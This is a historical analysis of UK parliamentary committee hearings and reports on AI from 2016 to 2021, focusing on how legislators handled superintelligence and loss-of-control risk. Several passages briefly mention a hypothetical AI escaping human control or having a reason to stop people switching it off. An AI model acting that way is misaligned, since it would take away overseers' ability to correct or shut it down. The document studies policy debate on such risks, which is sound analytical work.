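Eight members attended on 24 May, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). Blackwood began with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" and contrasted it with the view that general AI was still decades away. She asked Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, what was realistic. Jennings said narrow AI was already routine and general AI was an extremely long way off.

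Jim Dowd, a Labour member, asked whether the public didn't fear "an entity" that people might be unable to control. He also asked how anyone could ensure that a system which learns and adapts is learning what its makers intended. Stephen Muggleton, an AI researcher at Imperial College, said engineers needed a way to find exactly where such a system had failed, so that they could retrain it. Jennings said engineers could already prove that fixed software would or would not do certain things, if they were willing to pay for the work. He admitted that "we do not really know how to do" this in general for software that keeps adapting. Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, the umbrella body for public research funders, called this a fundamental problem.

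Graham Stringer, also Labour, then apologised for his next question but said he could not resist it. He asked whether there was any danger, "even in the middle distance", of AI getting out of control like Skynet, the weapons system in *The Terminator* that becomes self-aware and decides that it no longer wants human beings to look after it, and if not, why not.

Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said that a scenario like *The Terminator* was a very long way off and that science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. Jennings said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". Stringer asked whether it might happen further in the future, and Nelson replied that the future was notoriously difficult to predict. Stringer said, "But you're not ruling it out." Nelson answered that if people used and regulated the technology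 properly, such scenarios would be "headed off right away".

This answer was weak because regulating a learning system properly requires checking what it has learned, and Nelson had agreed a few minutes earlier that nobody knew how to do that reliably. The panel spoke frankly about this engineering problem but was relaxed about the film, as if the two were unrelated. Dowd's question about learning the wrong thing was much closer to Bostrom's argument than Skynet is, and Stringer had given the witnesses an easier question by bringing in the film.

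The jokes continued. Warman moved to unemployment by "setting aside the Skynet problem". Dowd said that *Star Trek*, an "infinitely better" series, had used the same plot. He then asked, more seriously, whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people even when ordered to. Buckingham called the laws "awesome", noted that Asimov's stories explore how they break down, and admitted he was starting to ramble. Nelson said that a research council workshop had replaced them with five principles, which he was reluctant to recite. Blackwood closed the session by drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

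Stringer's apology suggests that he found the subject slightly embarrassing for an MP and that a joke made it easier to raise. But he and Dowd both followed their jokes with serious questions, and neither got a good answer.

### Expert forecasts and advice to legislators

The other two witnesses that day were Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Blackwood asked them how close people were to building general-purpose machines that could handle complex problems.

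Cotton-Barratt said it was extremely hard to be confident about when AGI would arrive, but that several surveys of AI researchers had given surprisingly similar results. The average expert gave AGI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but that they know the technology better than outsiders do.

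These figures are hard to reconcile with what Jennings had said, since someone aged 30 in that room would be 64 in 2050. The two men were answering slightly different questions, because human-level AI might arrive without escaping human control. However, Jennings had been confident because nobody knew how to build anything of the kind, and the surveyed researchers evidently expected somebody to find out fairly soon. No member asked either witness about the difference. Blackwood did raise the 10% figure, but with Moyes, who said that he had no idea about general intelligence and worked on weapons.

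Cotton-Barratt did not name the surveys. Price cited one by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, so Bostrom's institute may have supplied the MPs with both the witness and some of the figures. But the figures reflected the opinions of AI researchers, and they were the only quantitative forecasts of human-level AI that anyone offered at the hearing.

Blackwood then asked what legislators should be thinking about immediately. Cotton-Barratt told them not to try to write definitive answers to the long-term questions, because it was too early. But when they made rules for the next few years' technology, he said, they should check whether the same rules would still work if the systems became radically more capable, because arrangements tend to last once made. He later gave the possible example of a ban on machines deciding to take lives, which might be worth keeping even if breaking it looked useful in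 the short term. He also suggested that a machine might make small decisions alone but should consult a person about important ones.

This was sensible advice, but hard to turn into a recommendation. A select committee usually asks a department to do something specific by a certain date, and "remain robust to much better AI" is not a specific action.

Stringer had asked how people could control a system without knowing how it reached its conclusions. Blackwood wondered whether some kind of active checking process could stand between people and the machine, and asked whether it was too early for such work or too few people were doing it. Cotton-Barratt said the problem was mostly that too few people were doing it. With most technologies it would be too early, he said, because research is easier once there is something to examine. He thought AI was an exception because it might transform society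 so drastically that people should work out in advance how to deal with more powerful systems.

Chris Green, a Conservative, said that in years to come people would want "a value alignment in some way" between machines and human moral codes, and asked how anyone would design it. Cotton-Barratt replied that many of the people worried about long-term AI were working on this, but had so far only drawn up research agendas. Green then asked about *Demolition Man*, a film in which machines fine people for swearing. Cotton-Barratt treated this as a worry about what governments might do with AI.

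Blackwood ended by mentioning *Captain America: Civil War*, a more recent cultural reference than the committee's earlier ones, and asking how government could prepare society. Cotton-Barratt said that making machines act in line with human interests could be easy or hard, and that reasonable people disagreed about which. He said the government should not assume it would be easy, and could fund research to find out.

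Under the counting rule, five of the eight members raised machines beyond human level or control: Blackwood, Dowd, Stringer, Green and Warman. A stricter count would give three, because Green's question began with cars and Warman mentioned Skynet only to drop it. Either share is higher than in the Lords debates, but it may not reflect deeper concern. Committee staff usually draft suggested questions for members, and "value alignment" sounds more like a phrase from a briefing note than an MP's own. Stringer's persistence with Nelson is better evidence of personal interest.

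The interest did not last into the next hearing. On 28 June, Blackwood asked the first panel about general-purpose machines, and three of the four witnesses said that such machines, or at least those in films, were a long way off. The fourth, Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte, thought things were moving that way "apace" but warned members not to overlook the automation already under way. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for that day is mostly about jobs and skills. Michael Osborne, who called general-purpose AI "a very distant prospect", appeared before the committee again in January 2023. The Independent reported that a doctoral student appearing beside him warned that superhuman AI "could kill everyone".

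### What reached the report

The committee agreed its report without a vote on 13 September 2016 and published it on 12 October. Blackwood had left the committee in July, and Dowd was not at the September meeting. Tania Mathias, a Conservative whose questions in May had been mainly about weapons, chaired it.

In the introduction, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted the warning by Hawking and the other three scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The committee neither endorsed nor disputed the warning, and turned to robots in the next paragraph. A footnote cites Price's evidence, but only for the point that general AI had not been developed.

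The introduction also loosely defines the AI of the time as software "that specializes in a single area or task". The wording comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Karran 2016), a submission written for Transpolitica, a futurist think tank. The definition was a fair description of AI in 2016, but an inquiry into AI defined this way would cover only narrow AI.

The chapter on ethics and law comes closest to discussing loss of control in its paragraphs on verification. After mentioning the "kill switch" project, the committee referred to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from that June by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper deals with accidents in machine learning, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to clean faster. The problems it describes also matter for much more powerful systems, but the committee said only that the researchers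 had considered how to make AI operate safely and reliably. The committee drew no conclusion about whether enough people were doing such work, the point on which Cotton-Barratt had been clearest.

| Raised with the committee | Treatment in the introduction and the ethics chapter |
| --- | --- |
| When human-level AI might arrive | A sentence on "continuing debate", without the survey figures |
| Checking that learning systems do what people intended | Four paragraphs, and a place among the key issues |
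| Decisions that nobody can explain | Four paragraphs, and a place among the key issues |
| Value alignment | Left out |
| Rules that would still work with far more capable AI | Left out |
| More research on controlling advanced AI | Two examples of current work, but no call for more |
| A standing body | Recommended, without an explicit long-term focus |

The committee quoted Cotton-Barratt on AlphaGo, transparency, medical privacy and Britain's "intellectual leadership", but left out most of what he had come to talk about. It listed the key issues as verification and validation, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. "Safety" could cover superintelligence, but it could also cover driverless cars. None of the eight conclusions and recommendations mentions general AI or machines beyond human control.

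Mathias presented the findings similarly. In the committee's press notice, carried in Wired-GOV's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), she says that AI has some way to go before it resembles *Star Wars* and that existing systems have narrow and specific roles.

An official document could discuss the subject in 2016. The White House science office published its own report on AI that same month. According to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the report acknowledged the discussion about AI risk and recommended research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". MIRI, a Californian non-profit, had lobbied for such research and was delighted. But the White House had held a workshop specifically on safety and control, whereas the MPs had asked only a few questions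 on the subject, among others on jobs, weapons and patient data.

### The Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The committee's main proposal on ethics was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It would examine the implications of "recent and potential developments in AI", draw up principles and advise the government of any regulation needed "on limits to its progression". Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and engineers, along with people from industry, campaign groups and the public.

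The committee did not explain the phrase "limits to its progression" in its report. It could mean limits on how capable anyone may make an AI system, or on where people use AI, for instance in weapons or surgery. The chapter contains no earlier argument for halting development at any point, and the committee thought it too soon for regulations covering the whole field. The idea may have come from the Warnock model, which both the joint submission and Jennings had recommended. Warnock's inquiry proposed a limit of this kind, under which scientists would not grow human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days.

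The Oxford and Cambridge centres could fairly claim only some of the credit for the commission, since the innovation charity Nesta had also called for a "Machine Intelligence Commission", with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. When Warman asked at the hearing whether AI needed its own ethics council, Cotton-Barratt was lukewarm, saying that the data science ethics council the government was already planning might be enough for now.

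The committee also dropped the feature that Price cared about most. A commission with such a broad remit could have studied superintelligence, but it would also have had to deal with bias, privacy and liability, which people were already complaining about. Price had expected long-term questions to lose out in just this way.

The Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposal on 21 October, nine days after the report came out, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. By then, the Royal Society (2016) had responded to the report by noting that it and the British Academy were already reviewing the governance of data and of technologies such as machine learning. It hoped the results would help the government decide how to govern AI.

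The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published the government's response on 16 January 2017, about a month later than the two-month target. The next day the two chairs of that review, Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation (Royal Society, 2017). They gave phones, smart meters, toys and other gadgets as examples of the technology. The committee had made no recommendation to the government about superintelligence.

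The government never set up the standing commission the committee had proposed. The inquiry formally closed on 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for a general election, so the MPs had less than four months to press for the commission. That November the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation instead.

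## The Lords committee on artificial intelligence, 2017–2021

When the government announced that centre in November 2017, the House of Lords was already well into a much larger inquiry. It had appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. The committee's members questioned Nick Bostrom, visited DeepMind and met researchers in Cambridge, so they had the chance to take up superintelligence, but they concluded that it was not among the important risks of AI.

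The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, was a partner in the law firm DLA Piper and co-chaired the all-party group on AI. The other 12 members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam, the Bishop of Oxford and Viscount Ridley, a science writer known for his optimism about technology. Giddens, Lord Holmes and Baroness Rock had all spoken in the 2016 debate in which Rees, who was not on the committee, warned of an intelligence explosion.

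According to the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee received 223 written submissions, more than three times as many as the Commons committee had, and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. A data science company also taught the members to program a neural network, a kind of software loosely modelled on the brain that was behind most of the recent advances in AI.

### Bostrom's evidence

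The committee held its first hearing on 10 October 2017, with Bostrom, Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge as witnesses. Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, was co-chairing a government review of the AI industry, and Wooldridge was head of computer science at Oxford. Bostrom had written the best-known book on superintelligence, but the word does not appear in the transcript of the hearing in the House of Lords' *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*.

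Clement-Jones began by asking for the biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade", which excluded most of what Bostrom was known for. Bostrom kept to the question and talked about search engines, advertising, self-driving cars, surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Clement-Jones asked what was limiting AI, Bostrom said it was good at recognising patterns but had very little common sense or ability to reason. How far that would change in ten years was an open question.

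Hall remarked that most of Bostrom's examples were "pretty negative", but Bostrom was more cautious than Wooldridge about timing. Bostrom thought self-driving cars might start to affect society within ten years, while Wooldridge called the technology "solved" and thought driverless vehicles on motorways were entirely plausible within five. Five years later, Britain had no driverless vehicles on general sale. Bostrom also doubted that AI would be the main cause of job losses over the next decade.

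Ridley, who had debated with Bostrom in Mexico the year before, raised the subject of general AI. He observed that the new systems learned from scratch instead of relying on human expertise, and so could in that sense "learn anything". He asked how this fit with Wooldridge's written evidence that there had been essentially no progress in general AI. Wooldridge replied that general AI was the field's big dream of conscious, self-aware machines. He said, "possibly provocatively", that nobody had made any substantial progress towards it, because all the real advances were in narrow tasks with plenty of data to learn from. He said it might be possible, but was "not in sight at the moment".

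Giddens asked whether the obstacle was a lack of progress or a matter of logic. He cited a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The person might answer perfectly without understanding any of the answers, and Searle argued that a computer is in the same position. Giddens thought a machine would need to live in the world and have a "saturated knowledge of human society" to master meaning, and he did not see how AI could ever achieve that.

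Bostrom answered that this objection applied better to older AI. An older program could use the letter A to stand for an apple but could not recognise an apple. Newer systems learned what apples look like from pictures, and a robot could connect that knowledge to its own movements. This was a fair reply to the point about symbols, although recognising apples falls far short of understanding human society.

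Nobody pointed out that a machine might do harm without understanding anything or being conscious. The machine in Bostrom's book that turns the Earth into computing hardware only has to be very good at reaching its goal. Giddens, however, was interested in general AI mainly because of "how far it will intrude into job markets", and the danger was not relevant to that question.

Bostrom brought up the long term himself when the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics and regulation. Wooldridge had just opposed a general law on AI, and Bostrom agreed with him, but added that it might not be too early to say how AI could serve the common good "if one really succeeds". He wanted a commitment, rather than a law for next year, that the "transition to the machine intelligence era" would benefit all of humanity and not just one company or country. Hall then recommended two Royal Society reports, and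 Holmes moved on to international collaboration.

Ridley later quoted a suggestion in the written evidence from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute that the government could begin by committing to AI research "for the common good". He asked whether this was like the Warnock report on fertility treatment, and whether settling the ethics early could attract researchers to Britain. Bostrom replied "Not exactly", because he did not think anyone could work out all the ethics of AI and put them in place. The year before, his institute had asked MPs for a commission on the Warnock model. He now suggested that Britain should occupy "the moral high ground", which might appeal to talented people who wanted responsible employers.

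These requests were very modest, though Bostrom was the witness best placed to alarm the committee. He did not explain why a highly capable machine might resist its makers, ask for research on controlling one, or propose a body to watch for its arrival. His colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt had been more direct with MPs. Bostrom may have thought peers would be more willing to listen to a small request, or he may just have been answering the questions.

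Under the counting rule, none of the 12 members present raised the concern at this hearing. Ridley and Giddens asked about machines that match people, but not about machines that surpass them or escape their control. At one Commons committee hearing, five of eight members had raised it, though some were joking. The peers had sent the witnesses their questions in advance and had to finish by 4.45, which partly explains the difference. But a member who was seriously worried could have asked Bostrom a supplementary question about control, as Graham Stringer had asked Philip Nelson in 2016.

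### Other researchers and the ministers

The committee drew more on the Oxford and Cambridge researchers when it considered crime. It cited the Future of Humanity Institute's warning that AI could automate spear phishing, the use of fraudulent emails tailored to individual victims. On 16 November members visited Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, directed by Huw Price. Researchers there told them that people working on AI were often naive about how others might use their results, and suggested that around 1% of AI research was too risky to publish.

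The committee put this to Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, who preferred guidelines to firm rules. He pointed out that 3D printers could make illegal guns but were also producing major medical advances. The committee then recommended that universities and research councils fund AI researchers only if the researchers had explained how others might misuse their work and what they would do to prevent it. Researchers associated with concerns about long-term AI risk could therefore influence a committee, at least when they talked about people misusing AI.

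Matt Hancock, the minister responsible for digital policy, and Lord Henley, a business minister, gave evidence in December. Hancock said the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would bring in ethicists "who understand what should be done" to work with the technical experts, but would not be a regulator. He compared it to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which came out of the Warnock inquiry. The comparison was generous to the centre, which would only advise, whereas the authority licenses fertility clinics and can revoke their licences.

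According to the committee's summary, the centre's remit included drawing up an ethical framework, recommending policy changes, helping organisations to share data and publicly advocating the benefits of the technology. In 2016 Price had asked MPs for a standing body with an explicit duty to monitor the long-term future of AI, but the remit included nothing like that.

The committee quoted Henley on the quantity and quality of the data held by the National Health Service, and Hancock on autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons were the one area where government policy came close to describing general AI. The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The ministry said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and probably would not for many years, if at all.

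The committee thought that this definition could imply some degree of sentience. Other governments mostly asked whether a person supervised the weapon or chose its targets. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, told the committee that Britain had set the bar so high that its definition was effectively meaningless. Hancock replied that there was no internationally agreed definition and that existing humanitarian law was sufficient to regulate future weapons. The committee recommended that the government bring its definition into line with other countries' within eight months. In effect, peers were complaining that by talking about a far-off machine, the government avoided talking about the machines that armed forces were already developing.

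### What the committee wrote about superintelligence

The committee published its report of about 180 pages on 16 April 2018. The report's main statements about general AI and superintelligence would together fill less than a page.

| Place in the report | Content | Whose view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | The committee has discussed superintelligent machines, but the real risks of AI are more mundane | The committee's |
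| Chapter 1, definitions | General AI could match and perhaps surpass people, but there has been "little to no progress" towards it | The committee's, citing Wooldridge |
| Chapter 1, history | Some experts in the 1960s expected to solve machine intelligence "within a generation" | The committee's account of past forecasts |
| Chapter 2, public attitudes | Superintelligence is a remote threat that distracts people from immediate ones | Witnesses', including John Naughton and Toby Walsh |

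The definitions had the most effect on the rest of the report, because the committee used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it said otherwise. The Commons committee had done much the same in 2016.

The committee's only cited evidence for "little to no progress" was Wooldridge's written submission. In person he had called this view provocative and a subject for discussion over a pint of beer, but the committee stated it as fact and did not present Bostrom's reply to Giddens alongside it. Wooldridge had been an AI researcher for 25 years, and many of his colleagues would probably have agreed with him, but nobody knew what progress towards general AI would look like. If researchers could not tell whether recent work on narrow AI was a step in that direction, they could infer little from the lack of obvious progress about how far they had to go.

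The committee gave its own judgement of superintelligence in the summary, writing that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It did not say that superintelligence was impossible or estimate when it might arrive. Because the committee mentioned superintelligence in the same sentence as a world without work, a reader could easily take the two as equally fanciful.

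The 11-page chapter on risks covers legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, but contains nothing about general AI or superintelligence. The committee came closest to discussing loss of control in the part on liability, where it could foresee an AI system causing harm after it "learns and evolves of its own accord". The committee asked the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, to consider whether existing legislation was adequate. Adequate legislation would help a victim get compensation, but only if the damage was limited and the courts still functioned.

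No recommendation in that chapter concerns superintelligence, but two of the five principles the committee proposed for an ethical code are relevant. One was that people should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity. This was almost exactly the commitment that Bostrom's institute had suggested, but it did not include his reason for wanting it, the transition to an era of machine intelligence. Another was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. Taken literally, this would cover a superintelligent machine, but it concerns power that people choose to give, and Bostrom feared a machine that would gain power its makers had never meant it to have.

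### Why the committee concentrated on the present

The committee compared AI to electricity, which started with a few niche uses and spread to almost every part of life. Electricity brought economic growth, a new cause of accidental death, and arguments about who should own and control it, and the committee expected similar effects from AI. The comparison works well for software that sorts emails or reads X-rays, but it fits superintelligence badly because a superintelligent system, unlike an electricity supply, could have goals and a reason to stop people from switching it off.

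Past disappointments also made the committee cautious. Excitement about AI had given way to disillusionment in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods researchers call "AI winters". In a 1973 official review of British research, James Lighthill had correctly doubted that general-purpose AI was achievable in the twentieth century.

But the committee qualified this history in its footnotes. The "within a generation" forecast came from one pioneer, Marvin Minsky. The committee was persuaded by Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder, who argued that later writers had exaggerated the period's hype and that many computer scientists had made far more moderate predictions. This weakens the lesson of that history. The overconfidence of a few people in the 1960s is a reason to distrust confident predictions about timing, including claims that nothing will happen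 for a long time.

The argument that superintelligence was a distraction came from witnesses, many of them AI researchers or people connected with AI development. They blamed Hollywood and inaccurate reporting for frightening the public, and feared hostility like that towards genetically modified crops in the 1990s. They had an interest in the public staying calm, while the research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had an interest in public concern about AI. By contrast, Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič told the committee that scientists themselves exaggerated what AI could do to win grants.

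The distraction argument has some merit for newspapers. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told the committee that an article with robots or AI in the headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks. The argument is less convincing as a reason for a committee with nine months and 180 pages to say so little about general AI. Members could have spent two or three pages on the subject without neglecting patients' data or biased software. They might, for instance, have adopted Cotton-Barratt's advice to MPs about making rules that would still work for far more capable AI.

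The best reason for the committee's choice was practical. It asked NHS England and the National Data Guardian for Health and Care to publish a framework for sharing patients' data by the end of 2018. It is much harder to think of an equally definite request it could have made about superintelligence, and Bostrom had not offered much help.

The choice does not seem to have divided the members. According to Hansard, Clement-Jones later thanked them in the House for "such a high degree of unanimity", though he also recalled some lively meetings about what to make of it all. On the day of the Lords debate in November 2018, he published an article in PoliticsHome that contrasted Elon Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons with Mark Zuckerberg's excitement about the technology. He wrote that the committee had looked beyond such views.

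### Critics of the report

The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published the day after the report, criticised the committee for what it had left out. It quoted the sentence about mundane risks and asked what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines. Its answer began with Stephen Hawking, who had died the month before. Hawking was evidence that serious people shared the fear, but he was a physicist, and the committee could have cited many AI researchers who disagreed with him.

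The UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn’t turn on us* (2018) made a better objection a day later. It emphasised the speed of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself Go and chess. In under 24 hours, AlphaZero overtook the best Go and chess software, which human programmers had spent years building. The post also quoted the committee's own definition of general AI and argued that the danger lay in general AI as well as in narrow systems that outperform people.

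AlphaZero counted against the claim of "little to no progress". DeepMind announced it in December 2017, while the committee was still taking evidence, and a program that masters several games is more general than one that masters a single game. It was still a small step, because few other tasks are like board games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner and which a program can lose a million times without harm. The committee could reasonably have decided that AlphaZero did not affect the claim, but it would have had to explain why.

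These critics were outside Parliament and had small audiences. When the Lords debated the report that November, Rees, the parliamentarian most likely to object, instead called it "timely and balanced" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018).

### The government's reply

The committee received the government's response on 28 June 2018, about 12 days after the two-month target. According to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), it came with a letter from two ministers, Sam Gyimah and Margot James. The government replied in turn to the committee's recommendations, none of which concerned superintelligence, so officials did not need to address the subject.

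In the introduction to the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), ministers called AI an "enabling and exponential group of technologies". They were talking about efficiency, productivity and innovation, though people worried about an intelligence explosion might also have used the word "exponential". The risks ministers mentioned there were in collecting and sharing data.

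The reply on public attitudes would have been the most natural place to mention superintelligence. The committee had advised the government not to promote an entirely positive view of AI, and to explain the risks as well as build trust. Ministers answered that they were working towards "a more constructive narrative around AI". They promised to bring experts together to base debate on evidence, and to help people make better-informed decisions about AI, but did not say which risks they would explain.

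The two sides disagreed more openly about whether people must be able to understand what a machine is doing. The committee had said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. For neural networks, this might mean waiting until researchers found a way to explain them. Members were thinking of patients and consumers, but the rule would also have slowed the use of much more powerful systems, which people could hardly control without knowing how they made decisions.

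Ministers resisted this. They agreed that transparency was important, but warned that too much emphasis on it could deter development, and that transparency might be "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning. The health department worried about losing useful diagnostic tools and preferred workarounds, such as showing how much weight an algorithm gives to each piece of information. In 2016 scientists had told MPs that they knew of no general way to check what a learning system would do, and two years later the government was treating that gap as a drawback to weigh against the benefits.

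The committee had also urged the government to support branches of AI research other than deep learning, because the next big advance might come from one of them. Ministers replied by listing the money they had already promised, including up to £950 million for the AI industry from public and private sources. Neither side asked whether such an advance might bring general AI closer, or whether some of the money should pay for research on controlling it.

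### The follow-up of 2020

The AI committee ceased to exist when it published its report, according to its UK Parliament page, so it could not press ministers any further. The Liaison Committee, which oversees Lords select committees, took over that job. It questioned ministers on 14 October 2020 and published the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2020), subtitled "no room for complacency", on 18 December.

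The follow-up was meant to assess how far the government had carried out the 2018 recommendations, though its subtitle sounds like a warning about dangerous machines. Such reviews tend to repeat the gaps in the original. The first committee had not asked ministers to do anything about superintelligence, so the second had no progress on it to check.

The task also did not oblige members to reconsider whether there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI, although by then they had more reason to do so. In the summer of 2020 the American company OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write simple computer code, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in a text. GPT-3 was unreliable and nobody had shown that it was a route to general AI, but it was clearly less narrow than a program that plays Go.

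The government replied to the Liaison Committee's follow-up report in February 2021. The Lords did not debate the report until May 2022, 17 months after its publication.

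## The Lords committee on extreme risks, 2020–2022

On 15 October 2020, the day after the Liaison Committee questioned ministers about AI, the House of Lords appointed the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning to examine how the state prepares for "disruptive national hazards". Britain was then in a pandemic for which it had turned out to be badly prepared. The committee's remit covered disasters of every kind, which suited superintelligence much better than the earlier inquiries into how AI would affect jobs, patients and the economy. Its members could discuss superintelligence without thinking it likely, because their task was to study rare and severe events.

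The chair was Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative and former chair of the Commons Defence Committee. Four of the other 11 members had a record on AI or catastrophe: Rees; Browne, who declared that he was a visiting researcher at Rees's Cambridge centre; Clement-Jones, who had chaired the AI committee; and Lord Willetts, a former science minister who had promoted the "eight great technologies", which included robotics. Judging by its membership, no committee of the period was more likely to take up catastrophic AI risk. According to its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions.

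### Who proposed the inquiry

Arbuthnot, who was in a good position to know, later told the House that the chaotic early response to Covid-19 had led Rees "to approach the powers that be" and suggest a special committee (House of Lords, 2023). Rees did not claim the credit in that debate, but Baroness Neville-Rolfe, replying for the government, called the report "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by him (House of Lords, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

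In *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, Brian and Hilton (2021) credited that all-party group, whose secretariat they worked for, with the creation of a new select committee, evidently this one. They were writing partly for their funders, and Arbuthnot did not mention the group when he described how the inquiry began. Their account and the one crediting Rees could both be true, since Rees and his centre supported the group's secretariat, but the evidence for Rees's part is much better.

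### How officials scored risks

Every two years the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, oversaw a classified National Security Risk Assessment. The government had published a new edition of the public version, the National Risk Register, in December 2020. The 2019 assessment covered about 130 risks. Each department identified risks in its own field and wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely. Officials then scored each scenario from one to five for its likelihood within the next two years, and again for its impact on things like human welfare, the economy and essential services. Each extra point meant a tenfold increase in likelihood or impact. The two scores determined the risk's place on a grid, and one department took responsibility for the risk.

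Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within 50 years. If the danger were the same every year, the chance in any two years would be about 0.4%. Officials could still assess a risk that low. The register includes solar storms severe enough to damage the electricity grid, which officials long treated as a once-in-a-century event, with about a 2% chance in any two years.

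But the danger from superintelligence changes over time, because people can't lose control of a machine before it exists. If the machine is 20 years away, the chance of a catastrophe in the next two years is nil, whether the chance over 50 years is 10% or 90%. Officials who looked two years ahead, and repeated the exercise every two years, could correctly leave the risk out nine times in a row. They would then have two years to prepare, provided they foresaw the machine's arrival.

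Likelihood was also hard to score. Officials used past records and numerical models where they had them, but there are no records of machines escaping control. If one expert puts the chance at one in ten and another at one in 100,000, their estimates are four tenfold steps apart, which is the full range of the one-to-five scale. Officials described the uncertainty in each assessment, but they still had to place the risk on the grid.

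The impact scale stopped at five, so an enormous impact could not make up for a low or doubtful likelihood. A disaster that killed everyone would get the same impact score as the mildest disaster rated five.

The short horizon made some sense. The assessment was a guide to what councils, emergency services and departments should prepare for, and emergency services can do little about a superintelligent machine that may or may not appear in the 2040s. The government could reasonably have left superintelligence to officials who studied the longer term. In June 2021 the Prime Minister announced an office whose work would include reporting on emerging technology, but the committee found no plans to use its findings in the risk assessment.

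The method also did badly with more familiar dangers. Before Covid-19, the government had projected up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. Arbuthnot put the actual toll by January 2023 at 211,000. He complained that officials had reclassified a severe solar storm from a one-in-100-year to a one-in-200-year event because more than a century had passed without one.

### The hearing on technology

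On 13 January 2021 the committee spent just over an hour on the risks of technology. Two of the four witnesses came from Cambridge: Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who had also sent evidence to MPs in 2016, and Stephen Cave, who ran the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The others were Caroline Gorski, head of a data and AI business at Rolls-Royce, and John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*. All 11 members present asked a question, according to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021).

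| Member | Question | Main answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbuthnot | What are the risks of depending on technology? | Thornhill: above all, cyberattacks. Cave: AI could make health care and power grids harder to oversee |
| O'Shaughnessy | Which technological risks do officials overlook? | Cave: the wide effects of AI. Thornhill: disinformation |
| Robertson | How much can Britain do alone? | Cave: most of what is needed, though shared standards for "responsible AI" would help |
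| Clement-Jones | How well do regulators manage new technology? | Thornhill: they still concentrate on the offline world |
| Browne | What follows from the recent hacking of well-defended organisations? | Thornhill: such conflict is now permanent |
| Thurso | What is Rolls-Royce's AI ethics framework for? | Gorski: making sure that people can trust AI where safety is critical |
| McGregor-Smith | What can government and the public learn from it? | Gorski: government should involve industry more; the framework needs simplifying for the public |
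| Triesman | How well do people understand AI? | Cave: about 40% in a survey described it fairly accurately |
| Rees | Will AI feed an arms race between hackers and defenders? | Beard: both sides already use it |
| Willetts | Should government do more to look ahead? | Beard: yes, openly and with a wide range of people |
| Mair | What one recommendation should the committee make? | Four answers, two of them about taking a broader view |

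None of these questions meets the counting rule. Nearer harms, mainly cyberattacks, disinformation and public mistrust, took up almost all the time. Existential risk from AI came up once, when Thornhill said that experts disagreed about it, with Stuart Russell at one end of the spectrum and Rodney Brooks at the other. Rees, who had cited Brooks's scepticism in the Lords in 2018, asked the next question, which was about hackers.

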